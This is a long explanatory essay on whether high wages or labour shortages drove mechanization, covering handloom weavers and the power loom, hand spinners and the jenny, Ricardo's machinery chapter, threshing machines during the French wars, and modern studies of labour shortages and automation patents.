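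After hand weavers' pay fell, their cheap labour slowed the spread of the power loom, as the break-even rule predicts. In 1819, sixteen years after Horrocks's patent, the Manchester spinner John Kennedy thought it "still problematical" whether the labour saved by power looms was worth the cost of the machinery and the need to keep it constantly at work. Cunningham thought few manufacturers had reason to risk their capital or popularity on a mill. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, Jelinger Symons, who investigated the weavers' condition for the government, reported in 1839 that power looms could already weave many fabrics that were still woven by hand only because of the "exceedingly low rate of wages".

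Low wages were only one reason handlooms survived. Power looms were also poorly suited to fine muslins, small orders and patterns that changed with fashion. In Bolton, which made fine goods, 7,000 to 8,000 people still wove by hand in 1834, while 733 worked the town's 1,466 power looms. Those figures don't show how much of the handweaving survived because labour was cheap and how much because the work was hard to mechanise. Symons's remark is useful here because he was writing about cloth that power looms could make but employers chose not to make on them.

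Manufacturers installed most of their power looms after weavers' pay had collapsed, because the looms kept getting faster. Early power looms had barely saved money when weavers earned 20s a week, but the improved ones were cheaper than weavers earning 6s. Improvements patented by Richard Roberts in 1822 raised the average speed to about 76 picks (passes of the weft thread) a minute, and by 1836 it was about 100. Power looms also struck the cloth with the same force every time, which no hand weaver could do. Customers liked the even cloth so much that dishonest manufacturers stamped hand-woven cloth "power-loom".

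Many weavers stayed in the trade anyway. The historian David Landes attributed this to obstinacy and a dislike of factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers also had few alternatives, because the cotton mills employed only about 10,000 weavers in 1817 and no other local industry was growing fast enough to take the rest. By 1840 the young were leaving. W. E. Hickson, another government investigator, felt most sorry for the old men who had waited for better times and were now too weak to do anything else.

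### Irish linen before and after the Famine

Allen's evidence from outside the cotton trade comes from Ulster, in the north of Ireland, which had a large linen industry. A cotton power loom could weave linen with small changes, mainly a stronger frame and an extra roller to ease the strain on the yarn, because linen stretches less than cotton. Yet in the 1840s, when British cotton manufacturers had largely given up hand weaving, Ulster manufacturers still wove linen by hand. Allen attributes this to cheap Irish labour. Ulster was close to Britain and shared its laws and much of its culture, and its manufacturers almost certainly knew about the power loom.

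Then the Famine of the 1840s killed or drove out a large part of the Irish population. Wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers began to install power looms for the coarser linens. William Charley explained in an 1862 book on the Irish linen trade that as long as a man would weave for a shilling a day, nobody expected a power loom to work much more cheaply. When wages rose and the population fell, he wrote, "it was admitted that the power-loom was at length required".

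This is better evidence than most, because the labour shortage came from a potato disease and not from conditions in the linen trade. But it is not quite the natural experiment that Allen calls it, because looms were getting faster throughout, from about 100 picks a minute in 1836 to 130 in 1842 and 200 by 1860. Some Ulster manufacturers would therefore have switched in the 1850s even at the old wage.

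The comparison between Ulster and Britain is weaker still. Ulster weavers earned a shilling a day, or 6s for a six-day week, and British cotton weavers averaged only 6s 3d in 1830. Hand weavers cost about the same in both places, yet British manufacturers went on buying power looms for cotton while Ulster manufacturers did not buy them for linen. Linen may have been harder to weave by machine than Allen allows, or British mill owners may have benefited from thirty years of experience with the looms. Either way, hand weavers' wages alone cannot explain the difference. The Ulster case is also about adopting a loom that had already been invented elsewhere, so Allen has to imagine an Irish inventor who would have found the task hopeless.

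### Did high pay cause the invention?

Cartwright is the obvious difficulty for the view that high wages prompted the power loom. He began in 1784 and had done most of his work by 1790, when weavers, by Allen's calculation, earned about as much as labourers. The spinners at Matlock worried that nobody would be available to weave the yarn. Hicks could have called that an expected rise in wages, and Rosenberg could have called it a bottleneck. Horrocks is no easier to classify, because he started in 1795, seven years into the golden age by Radcliffe's dates but just before it by Allen's. Radcliffe, who paid for the work on the dressing machine, was mainly alarmed that Britain was exporting yarn for foreigners to weave.

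Allen can reply that having the idea was the easy part. He treats invention as mostly engineering, a long and expensive process of making a bad machine good enough to sell, and he argues that high pay shortened it. In a later reply to his critics, he writes that the wages of handloom weavers, relative to the cost of machinery, drove the "perfection" of the power loom. This claim is narrower than saying that wages caused the loom's invention, and it fits the evidence better.

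The numbers behind even the narrower claim are fragile. Allen's model predicts one event, the speed at which Horrocks's loom came into use, which many other models could also predict. At 35 picks a minute, the mill earned less than 10%, so by Allen's own standard the loom was not quite worth buying. Consistent with this, Horrocks failed in business, and ten years after his patent the country had only 2,400 power looms. The calculation also applies the average prices of 1800–14 to all ten years of a mill's life. An owner who built in 1810 would have sold about half his cloth after the boom ended, and a cautious owner might have foreseen this.

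A deeper problem with imagining the cotton boom without the high wages is that the two came together. Weavers could have stayed on a labourer's wage through the boom only if far more people had been ready to take up handloom weaving, and then cloth would have been cheaper and the trade probably larger. Each power loom would have saved less in wages, but there would have been more work for power looms. Allen's model includes only the smaller saving.

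Allen concludes that without the golden age the invention of the power loom "might never have happened". This seems too strong, because the speed needed without it was less than twice what Horrocks achieved, and Cartwright had already spent a fortune on looms that were unprofitable at any wage. Allen's best argument is that mechanics improved the loom after 1803 largely because mills were using it. It is hard to see who would have paid for the same improvements to a machine that no mill could run at a profit.

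Research on American weaving suggests that this kind of experience mattered a great deal. An American weaver minding seven or eight power looms in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth an hour as one working a single handloom in 1802. Bessen, in *More/Better Machines*, attributes much of the saving in labour to knowledge and skill that the weavers acquired, and finds that wages and prices influenced how much they learned. If British mills were similar, a few years' head start could have been a large advantage.

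High pay very probably brought the power loom into mills sooner, perhaps by ten or twenty years, but it probably did not start the search for one. This is only one machine in one industry, where weavers were highly paid because an earlier machine had created a shortage of them.

### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He retracted this two years later in a chapter added to the third edition of his *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He now wrote that workers' opinion that machinery often harmed them was "conformable to the correct principles of political economy" and not the result of prejudice or error.

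Ricardo had previously reasoned that when a machine replaces workers, the capital that used to pay them still exists, and its owner will hire them to make something else. He decided that he had overlooked that the owner may have turned that capital into the machine. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, and he lives on the £2,000 profit. One year he has half of them build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000, he is as rich as before, but he has only £5,500 left for wages. If the machine then earns him the same £2,000 a year, he has no reason to regret the change, even though he now pays less than half as much in wages.

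Ricardo heavily qualified his argument. Machines make goods cheaper, so capitalists can save more out of the same profit, and in time those savings employ people again. He also thought that inventions usually arrive gradually and draw on new savings rather than money already going to wages, and that a country that discouraged machinery would only drive its capital abroad. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, describes the opposite lessons readers drew from the chapter. Thomas Malthus and J. R. McCulloch thought it supported workers who opposed machinery, while John Stuart Mill and, much later, John Hicks found in it the argument against those workers' position.

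Ricardo anticipated Hicks's theory of induced innovation in the same chapter. He wrote that machinery "can frequently not be employed until labour rises", because whatever raises wages does not also raise the value of machines. He also compared Britain with America but, unlike Habakkuk, expected English employers to be more inclined to use machines, because food was more expensive in England.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the handloom weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819, when weavers were protesting and petitioning, and sat on a committee on poor relief. In 1817 he had considered and rejected a theoretical argument very like his later one, so something other than theory may have moved him. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. In his chapter, he mentions a cotton manufacturer only in passing and never mentions weavers. He also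 describes an employer who turns his wage fund into a machine, whereas most weavers lost their living because the price of cloth fell.

Acemoglu and Johnson use the episode to ask when higher productivity raises wages. Wages depend on labour's marginal product, which can fall when a machine takes over a task, even as output per worker rises. They describe two ways that productivity growth can still raise wages. Cheaper production may increase hiring in the same industry or a related one, as machine spinning did for weavers. The power loom had no comparable effect, because spinning was already largely mechanized and clothing was too small a part of household spending for cheaper cloth to create much demand elsewhere. New technology may also create new kinds of work, as railways and heavy industry did, but this was not widespread in Britain until after about 1850.

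Acemoglu and Johnson add a political condition, that workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832, fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. The average wage across the cotton industry, counting hand weavers and mill workers together, fell from 200d a week in 1806 to 108d in 1820, although productivity was rising fast. Mill workers' pay hardly changed, so the average fell almost entirely because of the hand weavers. Most of that fall came before power looms were common, so it is weaker evidence about automation than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest. The period from about 1820 to 1850 supports their argument better, because machines spread through weaving while mill workers' real wages barely rose.

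Real wages across the economy are more disputed. Between 1770 and 1833 they rose by 8% to 40%, depending on the series, and even the highest figure is modest for sixty years of industrial growth. Acemoglu and Johnson expect AI to follow the same pattern if employers use it mainly to replace workers and monitor the rest. They think workers would do better if AI gave them new tasks or better information for their decisions, provided they could also bargain for part of the gain.

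## Hand spinning, a low-wage trade that went early

The cheap machine-made yarn that brought weavers their good years also displaced the hand spinners, a much larger and poorer group. Spinning is the main counterexample to the claim that well-paid trades were mechanized first, because inventors began to mechanize it in the 1760s, almost forty years before Horrocks patented his loom. Allen accepts that spinners were poor but argues that their time was expensive enough to make a machine worth buying.

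### The jenny and the water frame

James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built the first spinning jenny in about 1764. One hand-turned wheel drove a row of spindles. The spinner gripped several strands of loose cotton in a sliding clamp, drew the clamp back to stretch them while the spindles twisted them, and then pushed it forward to wind up the thread. Any competent carpenter could make a jenny out of wood.

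Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, stretched the cotton between pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the one before. Its thread was stronger than the jenny's, but its rollers and gears required precise metalwork. According to *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020), Arkwright worked with a clockmaker named John Kay (not the inventor of the flying shuttle), and they borrowed a smith and a watch-tool maker from an instrument maker in Warrington for the heavier parts.

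### Allen's case for the jenny

Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, assumes that a "sturdy, hardworking" young woman could spin a pound of coarse yarn in a full day, and that she earned 8d for it during most of the eighteenth century before the jenny. Few women spun all day, and he puts the typical spinner's work at 40% of full time, which lowers her average to 3.2d a day. Women also worked the jenny, so their low wages made the machine less attractive.

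Allen's full-time wage series rises from 2.25d a day in 1589 to 6d in 1700, 8d in 1750 and 12d in the early 1770s. In his view, the rise explains why nobody invented the jenny earlier, and lower French wages explain why the French had less use for it.

The comparison with France depends on the assumptions about a spinner's hours. Allen first assumed that a woman with a jenny would make the same amount of yarn as before and stop work sooner. Three economists, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, objected in 2011 that she would more likely work the same hours and sell more yarn, and on that assumption the jenny paid in France too. Allen accepted the change but added the cost of related work such as carding, or combing out the fibres, and again found that the jenny paid in England and not in France. By his figures, a pound of cotton yarn took 2.07 days of labour, including one day of spinning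 and 0.8 days of carding, so a jenny that tripled the speed of spinning would have cut the total labour by only about a third.

### What the merchants' books record

Humphries and Schneider traced Allen's wage series to its sources and found that much of it comes from accounts by pamphleteers and travellers. Some of these writers were campaigning for a branch of the cloth trade and wanted it to look generous. The 12d figure probably comes from a single remark by Arthur Young.

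Their own data come mostly from account books, including those of merchants, workhouses and charitable schemes. One of the best is the cashbook that Thomas Griggs, an Essex cloth manufacturer, kept in 1758–59, which records payments to 69 named spinners. They averaged 3.36 pounds of yarn a week, and even the fastest quarter spun only about 4 pounds, well short of a pound a day. The table compares the resulting average earnings with Allen's series and with what women earned in casual day labour.

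| Period | Allen, full-time spinner (d a day) | Humphries and Schneider, average spinner (d a day) | Observations behind the average | Women's casual day wage (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1580s | 2.25 | 3.62 | 5 | 2.22 |
| 1700s | 6 | 5.71 | 3 | 5.50 |
| 1750s | 8 | 3.68 | 703 | 6.31 |
| 1760s | — | 3.19 | 26 | 6.54 |
| 1770s | 12, then 8 | 4.47 | 60 | 6.19 |

The averages show no boom just before the jenny. The high figure for the 1700s rests on three observations and comes sixty years too early.

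The travellers also appear to have exaggerated wages. Humphries and Schneider find that, for the same kind of worker, fibre and year, wages in account books were about a third lower than those the commentators reported. Employers' complaints are no more reliable. In 1760 the merchant George Wansey complained that his workers were "scarce, saucy and bad" and that he expected to make £100 less than the year before, but he made £630, up from £521.

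### How long did a spinner work?

Allen replies that these averages are what his model predicts. He never claimed that an ordinary woman earned 8d a day, and his 3.2d for a typical part-time spinner is close to their figures after 1730. The two sides therefore roughly agree on what spinners earned but disagree about how much work they did to earn it.

He also objects to the sample. Girls attended spinning schools because they could not yet spin, and parishes gave relief to women who could not support themselves, so he expects both groups to have been slow. Spinners at Newbury, which he treats as the only commercial business in the productivity records, averaged 10.48 pounds a week in 1628–30.

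Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, answer that Newbury was a charitable foundation too, and that its spinners made coarse yarn for the edges of cloth at only 1¾d to 2d a pound. They add that paupers were a normal part of the workforce, since merchants competed for workhouse contracts. They also doubt that women so poor would have turned down paid work, and think spinners worked full days when there was fibre to spin and did other jobs when there was none.

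The account books cannot settle this, as the entries for Widow Watson, one of Griggs's spinners, show. She brought in 63 pounds of yarn over 32 weeks, or about 2 pounds a week. Griggs was paying roughly 7d a pound, so she earned about 14d a week. The cashbook records the dates when she delivered yarn but not the hours she worked. If she spun for six full days a week, she earned little more than 2d a day, but if she spun for only two, she earned 7d a day, nearly Allen's figure.

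Allen therefore turns to other evidence on speed. Richard Guest's history of the cotton trade puts the cost of spinning a pound of cotton weft in 1760 at 9d. Allen divides this by the 8.275d a day that women earned in farm or domestic service and concludes that a pound took 1.09 days. This works only if spinning paid as well as service, which is the point in dispute. Allen defends the assumption with Daniel Defoe's remark of 1724 that young women refused to become dairymaids because they could earn 7s to 8s a week by spinning. Humphries and Schneider point out that this was more than a male farm labourer earned.

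Guest also gives enough detail to calculate a spinner's earnings without assuming a wage. A weaver used 12 pounds of weft in 14 days and needed three adults to prepare and spin it. Preparation cost as much as spinning, so Humphries and Schneider count one and a half of the three adults as spinners, each producing 0.57 pounds a day. At 9d a pound, a full-time cotton spinner would have earned about 5d a day. If the 14 days included two Sundays off, she produced 0.67 pounds and earned 6d per working day. That is less than Allen's 8d but well above the averages in the account books.

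Two American sources on how much a hand spinner could produce are less help than they first appear. A United States government inquiry of 1899 put hand spinning at 1.15 days per pound of cotton yarn, very close to Allen's figure. But hardly anyone in the country can still have been spinning cotton by hand by then, and the report does not name its informants. Thomas Jefferson had earlier recorded that enslaved women on his estate, under close supervision, could spin 8 ounces of cotton, 15 of short wool or 19 of linen in a day. Humphries and Schneider count this as support for their position. The cotton figure does support it, but 15 ounces of wool is almost the pound a day that Allen estimates.

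Full-time spinners probably earned more than 3d or 4d a day but less than 8d. Nobody has data on their hourly pay, and more account books of the same kind would not provide it.

### The price of a pound of yarn

The merchant Griggs paid 7d for a pound of yarn whether Widow Watson took one day or three to spin it, so he did not need to know her hours. If merchants were the ones who wanted a machine, the figure to examine is therefore the piece rate, which was their labour cost per pound. Hours matter if the spinner bought the jenny herself, as she does in Allen's later model, because the machine saved her own time.

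In 2,187 observations of piece rates, Humphries and Schneider find no upward trend and no peak around 1760, after allowing for the fibre, the worker and the type of source. If anything, rates were nearly 3d a pound lower in the 1760s than in the 1750s, and rose again in the 1770s, when jennies were already in use. Allen's 2018 reply omits the 12d figure without explaining why. Without that figure, his full-time wage series is flat from 1750 to 1779, so it no longer supports his timing either.

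The piece-rate records seldom give the fineness of the yarn, which affected the rate. More seriously, Hargreaves and Arkwright were mechanizing cotton spinning in Lancashire, while most of the data concern wool spun elsewhere. In the original dataset, only two wage observations from the 1760s are known to be for cotton, and only one is known to come from north-west England. Humphries and Schneider accept that cotton yarn was hard to get in some places at some times, and their data could have missed a local jump in its price.

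Even a flat English rate could help explain why the jenny suited England better than France, provided the French rate was lower. But Allen's French wages come from much the same kind of commentator as his English ones, and Humphries and Schneider call for a study of what French spinners were actually paid. Until that is done, the French half of his argument is largely untested.

### Low wages and skilled mechanics in 41 counties

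Wages also varied within England, and the textile industry ended up in areas where they had been low. In the published version of their study, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) compare English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. They find that industry grew where wages were initially low and mechanical skills were high, while literacy, banks and nearness to coal explain little of where it grew.

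The outcome is the share of men in each of the 41 counties who worked in textiles in 1831. Wages are those of farm labourers in the 1760s. No census recorded occupations in the eighteenth century, so they estimate skills from the 1851 census. They take men in their sixties, who would have been apprentices in the 1790s, and calculate what share of those born in each county were mechanics or toolmakers. They also allow for latitude and for how close each county was to large markets.

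In the 2020 version, the elasticity of a county's textile share is about 2.0 with respect to skills and −6.1 with respect to wages (standard errors 0.5 and 1.9). A county with 10% more mechanics therefore had a textile share about 21% larger, and one with wages 10% lower had a share about 90% larger. Together with access to markets and latitude, skills and wages account for 70% of the variation between counties. Gloucestershire, which had dominated woollen cloth in the mid-eighteenth century, had few mechanics and lost the industry to West Yorkshire.

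Mechanics may have moved to places where mills were already growing, or trained there because of the mills. To address this, Kelly and colleagues predict each county's skills from the fee for a watchmaking apprenticeship in 1750–80, which was lower where there were many masters. The coefficient on skills then rises to 3.2, and the coefficient on wages becomes −5.2. *The Last Crusade*, a review of the article, casts doubt on this solution because trade or early industry could also have attracted the masters. It adds that removing the influence of mills on skills should have made the skills coefficient smaller. Berg and Hudson argue that Atlantic markets did much to create these skills.

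The skills explanation fits the water frame much better than the jenny, which a carpenter alone could build. Many men working in textiles in 1831 were still handloom weavers, so the results describe where the industry settled and are only indirect evidence of where machines replaced people.

Kelly and colleagues believe their wage result helps to disprove theories like Allen's. It is strong evidence against the idea that, within England, industry grew where labour was most expensive. But it cannot refute a claim about England and France, as a simple example shows. Suppose a hand spinner takes a day to make a pound of yarn, while a mill needs a quarter of a day's labour plus 4d for the machinery.

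| | Daily wage | Hand-spun yarn, per pound | Mill yarn, per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5d | 5d | 5¼d |
| Northern England | 7d | 7d | 5¾d |
| Southern England | 9d | 9d | 6¼d |

A mill would be profitable anywhere in England but not in France, as Allen believes. Yarn travels easily between English counties, so the northern mills, with their lower wages, would undersell both the southern mills and the southern hand spinners, and the industry would grow in the north, as Kelly and colleagues find. The example assumes that tariffs and freight keep French yarn out. High wages relative to the cost of machinery could therefore explain why England mechanized before France, even though low wages drew the mills to the north of England.

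The example shows only that the two findings are compatible. Kelly and colleagues reject Allen's view of France for separate reasons. Besides their argument about output per worker, they think highly skilled labour was considerably cheaper in England, which is why English artisans kept moving to France for better pay.

### Why mechanize cheap work?

The size of the trade made up for how little a machine could save on each spinner, and the jenny was cheap to build.

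Yarn could also be scarce without becoming expensive. Guest's weaver needed three adults to keep him supplied, and merchants met growing demand by looking further afield. Griggs had about 400 spinners in 22 parishes. John Hart, a sailcloth manufacturer in Warrington, employed about 8,000 in 1756 and needed 30 people just to distribute the flax. Lancashire brought in linen yarn from Ireland and Germany. Merchants also had some power to hold spinners' rates down. In Suffolk, they met once a year to fix them. Allen doubts that this was general, since 60 to 80 blanket makers in Witney were all looking for spinners. But where merchants could recruit in another village instead of paying more, a shortage would have led to longer distances and delays rather than higher wages, and a wage series would miss it. This fits Rosenberg's idea of a bottleneck better than Hicks's theory.

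Quality was another reason to mechanize spinning. Thousands of women working at home produced uneven thread, and English hand spinners seldom made cotton strong enough for the warp, so Lancashire weavers used linen warps. Fine all-cotton cloth came from India. The water frame's thread could serve as warp, so British manufacturers could now make all-cotton cloth, which had been hard to make with hand-spun thread however little they paid their spinners.

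Humphries and Schneider suggest that another motive was to get more work out of children. Girls earned about half as much as women from spinning, mostly because they spun less. A writer at the time described children of nine to twelve working early jennies easily, and when a museum tried the machines out in the 1970s, adults had to bend double to use them. But a merchant who paid by the pound lost nothing when a child was slow, so faster children would have helped him only if he could then cut the rate per pound, or if he ran a workshop and paid by the day. Allen adds that the machines could not have been a way of replacing expensive men, because spinning was already women's work. Men later took over much of it, on the mule.

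*The Last Crusade* cites a 1988 count in which only 3.7% of British patentees named saving labour as their aim. The true share was probably higher, because inventors who feared an angry crowd had good reason not to mention that aim. Spinning was automated even though its labour was cheap, and the shortage of yarn and the demand for better thread seem to have been at least as important as the spinners' pay.

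### What happened to the spinners

Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Schneider, whose full study appeared in 2026, estimates that there were 700,000 hand spinners, or 8% of the population, which is at the low end of the range. Estimates based on how slowly people spun run from 1.18 to 1.38 million, because more spinners were needed if each produced less. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier version of the study, dates the first effects on women and their households to the 1780s.

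Nobody collected unemployment statistics, so Schneider relies on descriptions of local work. The largest set comes from a government inquiry into poor relief in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none at all. Nineteen percent said work was seasonal, an answer that partly overlaps with the first. These figures reflect local respondents' impressions, and some of the shortage may have had other causes, such as changes in farming.

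Schneider's comparison of the same places over time is more persuasive. He matched parishes in the 1834 inquiry with places that Arthur Young had described decades earlier. Around 1770, women could find work in all of these places, and more than 40% had spinning. By 1834, none reported any spinning, half had little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth had only seasonal work.

The new mills could not employ so many people. In 1851, less than 1% of the population worked in the factory jobs that the machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider estimates that people equal to about 7.5% of the population had to find something else to do. Many must have succeeded, but women had turned to spinning in the months when farms did not need them, and in much of the country nothing replaced it. Allen disagrees about wages, but he calls the spinners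 the first case of mass technological unemployment and considers their lost earnings a major cause of rural poverty in the late eighteenth century.

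## What labour shortages show about wages and machines

The evidence on weavers and spinners leaves it unclear whether high wages led to the machines. More records of both wages and machines would not settle the question, because the two can occur together for other reasons. Machines can raise wages, as cheap machine-made yarn did for the weavers. Skill can also bring both high wages and machines to a district, even if no employer there is trying to save labour.

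Wages may also stay the same when demand for labour changes. In 1832 the Poor Law Commission, a government inquiry into poor relief, asked the parish of Burnham in Buckinghamshire about threshing machines, which beat the grain out of harvested corn. The parish replied that farmers had "instantly" employed fewer men, but that wages had not changed at all.

Studying a sudden loss of workers avoids much of this, provided the cause had nothing to do with machines. A war, a flood or a new immigration law can take workers from some places and leave others alone. If employers in the places that lost workers then install more machines than similar employers elsewhere, the shortage is probably the reason. The weak point of this comparison is always that the two groups of employers may differ in other ways.

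### Threshing machines and the wars with France

*Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2026) uses Britain's wars with France between 1793 and 1815 in this way. The detailed figures below come from an earlier draft (2022). The Royal Navy grew from about 16,000 men in 1792 to 160,000 in 1812, and the army reached 200,000 in 1813. At the peak, 10% to 14% of the country's adult male workforce was in the army or navy. Some districts lost far more men than others, and labourers seldom moved to fill the gaps, because people who left their parish gave up their right to poor relief there.

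The study is about farming, which, unlike cotton spinning, went on almost everywhere. Threshing took up about half of all the labour on English farms from November to March. The Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle introduced a threshing machine in 1786. It eventually did the job with a tenth of the workers, according to Caprettini in *How the first industrial country fought its way to riches* (University of St.Gallen, 2026). Early models were expensive and unreliable, and at first they were common only in northern England, where farm wages were higher. During the wars the machines spread south. An official survey of Dorset in 1812 attributed this mainly to "a scarcity of labourers", felt most in coastal districts.

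Voth and colleagues measured the shortage by tracing about 30,000 sailors and 15,000 soldiers to their home parishes through naval and army pay records. They counted machines by searching newspapers for advertisements of farm sales, which usually listed the equipment, and found 4,875 machines from 1790 to 1830. Most of these, such as threshers, horse rakes and reapers, saved labour. The other 997 were turnip cutters, chaff cutters and cake crushers, which prepared animal feed. Farmers had done little of that work before, so these machines added to the work on a farm. Acemoglu showed that scarce labour should encourage only the technology that replaces workers. If recruitment merely happened to be heavy in prosperous districts, farmers there should have bought more of both kinds of machine.

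Voth and colleagues divided England and Wales into hexagons of 120 square kilometres and kept 2,603 of them, excluding mainly towns and areas far from a newspaper. Hexagons with more recruits had more labour-saving machines, even after allowing for population, soil, banks, local skills and the number of farms advertised. The feed machines had no such link with recruitment as a whole, but they had a small one with army recruitment.

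Machines could still have caused the recruitment. In *Where have all the workers gone?*, Caprettini points out that a labourer who lost his winter threshing to a machine had a good reason to enlist. Being near a city might also have brought both recruiters and new ideas.

### Deep water as an instrument

Voth and colleagues deal with this by using the depth of the sea as an instrument, meaning something that changes the suspected cause (here, recruitment) but can affect the outcome only through it. Each naval captain had to find his own crew, and at least half of all sailors served under compulsion. A warship would anchor offshore and send a press gang, a party that seized men for service, to the nearest beach in small boats. The largest warships needed about 15 metres of water to anchor safely, so where the seabed sloped gently, they had to stay far out and the boats could not easily reach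 land.

The comparison covers 886 hexagons within 15 kilometres of the coast and allows for each one's distance from the shore, so the remaining difference is whether the water nearby was deep. Two Norfolk districts, Smithdon and Clackclose, illustrate the method. They were 32 kilometres apart, with similar soil and about 1,000 people each, but Smithdon was 2.4 kilometres from deep water and Clackclose was 39. The navy recruited in Smithdon but not in Clackclose, and the advertisements list 14 labour-saving machines in Smithdon and seven in Clackclose.

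The table gives the number of extra machines per hexagon associated with a doubling of recruitment, calculated from the coefficients in the earlier draft.

| Comparison | Labour-saving machines | Feed machines |
|---|---|---|
| All areas, army and navy recruits, no instrument | 0.07 | 0.01 (no clear effect) |
| Coastal areas, navy recruits, using sea depth | 0.7 to 1.1 | −0.03 to 0.12 (no clear effect) |
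| Average number of machines in a coastal hexagon | 1.4 | 0.3 |

One extra machine is a large effect where the average was 1.4, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the higher of the two coastal estimates runs from almost no extra machines to about two.

Several checks support the instrument. Of the depth lines at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 metres, only the 15-metre line predicts where the navy had its ports. Deep water had no connection with army recruitment or with the main commercial ports, which served smaller ships. In coastal areas where the navy found no recruits, deep water made no difference to the number of machines.

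The estimate using sea depth is more than ten times the simple one, which calls for some caution. Voth and colleagues attribute the gap to poor measurement. They had records for about a third of the navy's ships and could trace only a third of the sailors on them, and the resulting errors make a real link look weaker. The navy also preferred trading towns, where there was little grain to thresh. These explanations are reasonable, but a gap this large could also mean that deep water affected farming in some other way. For example, anchored fleets needed food, which may have raised local demand for grain. The feed machines are an imperfect control for this, because all three types were for keeping animals, while threshers were for grain.

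The 2026 abstract states that the evidence "suggests" the link is causal, whereas the draft claimed to be the first to demonstrate a large causal effect. The more cautious wording seems about right. There is also good supporting evidence on wages. A writer on Yorkshire farming reported in 1800 that pay had risen by 20% to 25% because the army and navy had taken so many men, and Caprettini adds that wages in parliamentary reports were generally higher where recruitment was heavier.

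### Why mechanics mattered as well

Kelly and colleagues found that textile manufacturing grew where wages were low and mechanics plentiful, and took this as evidence against Allen. The evidence from farm machines suggests that skill and scarce labour worked together. Voth and colleagues used apprenticeship records from 1710 to 1791 to identify places that had trained wheelwrights, watchmakers, blacksmiths and similar craftsmen. In places with at least two such apprentices, a doubling of recruitment was associated with about 0.28 more labour-saving machines. In places with one or none, the figure was about 0.02, which was not distinguishable from zero. A farmer short of men had little use for a thresher that nobody nearby could repair. Country banks also strengthened the response to shortages, presumably because a thresher was a large purchase.

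The result on mechanics is weaker evidence than the main finding because it comes from the simple comparison, not the one using sea depth. The 2026 abstract says only that the effect of scarcity "appears to be larger" where skills were abundant. The earlier draft also linked wartime recruitment to better threshing machines at agricultural shows between 1841 and 1872, but the new abstract omits this claim.

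When the soldiers and sailors came home after 1815, farmers kept the machines. Caprettini describes high unemployment and more than a decade of depressed wages. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) connects the threshers with the farm riots of the 1830s. A temporary shortage had therefore caused a lasting fall in the demand for labour, much as the weavers' short golden age had helped to bring in the power loom. In this case, though, Meikle had built his machine seven years before the wars started, so the shortage explains why farmers installed threshers but not why he invented one.

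### A flood and an immigration law

Two more shortages occurred in American farming. In 1927 the Mississippi flooded a large part of the South, where white landowners relied on poorly paid Black workers. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared flooded counties with similar nearby counties that stayed dry. Black residents left the flooded counties immediately and did not return. In the following years, landowners there modernized their farms and used more capital relative to landowners in the dry counties.

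Landowners had tried to stop people leaving because they profited from a system that used a great deal of cheap labour. So the flooded counties mechanized because they had lost that labour, as the break-even rule predicts, rather than because farmers had noticed a better method. But a flood also ruins buildings and equipment, and a landowner who has to replace everything may buy newer machinery whatever labour costs.

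The second shortage was deliberate. In late 1964, the American government ended the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican workers called braceros to US farms. It excluded almost half a million of them in the hope of improving pay and employment for farm workers already in the country. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had depended heavily on braceros with states that had not. They could not detect any effect on farm wages or employment, and could rule out the wage rise that standard theory predicts if farming methods stay the same. They attribute this to farmers switching to methods that needed less labour and changing which crops they grew.

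A shortage of workers can bring in machines with little rise in wages. The machine in the earlier example replaced four workers and was worth buying once they earned more than 17s a week. Suppose workers earn 16s, and a shortage would raise their pay to 22s if there were no machine. With the machine on sale, no employer needs to pay more than 17s, so employers buy machines until the shortage is over. An economist looking only at wages would see a rise of a shilling and might conclude that labour costs had little to do with the machines. This is a further reason to count missing workers where possible. A shortage can have so little effect on pay only if employers already have a usable machine, or something close to one.

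Another possible explanation for the flat wages is that other workers took some of the braceros' places. But the end of the programme also seems to have affected invention. In a 2023 article summarized by Hémous and colleagues, Shmuel San found that innovation shifted towards labour-intensive crops after the supply of Mexican workers fell.

Some labour shortages have had less clear results. *Labor Scarcity, Technology Adoption and Innovation*, Franck's study of cholera epidemics in nineteenth-century France, found effects on technology adoption that Voth and colleagues describe as ambiguous.

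### Wages and automation patents

The best modern evidence on invention comes from companies that make machinery. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether these companies patent more automation technology when their customers' wages rise. The details of the method are from a 2024 version of the paper.

Patent offices do not label inventions as automation, so the economists had to identify automation patents themselves. They began with about 2,100 technical categories of machinery, each defined by one official patent code or a combination of codes. They searched the text of European patents for words such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor", and calculated the share of patents in each category that contained them. If the share was high enough, they counted every patent in that category worldwide as automation. This misclassifies some patents,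 but inventors describe similar machines in very different words, so the wording across a category of at least 100 patents is a better guide than the wording of a single patent. To check the classification, the economists looked at American industries and found that those using more of this automated equipment saw a relative decline in routine work.

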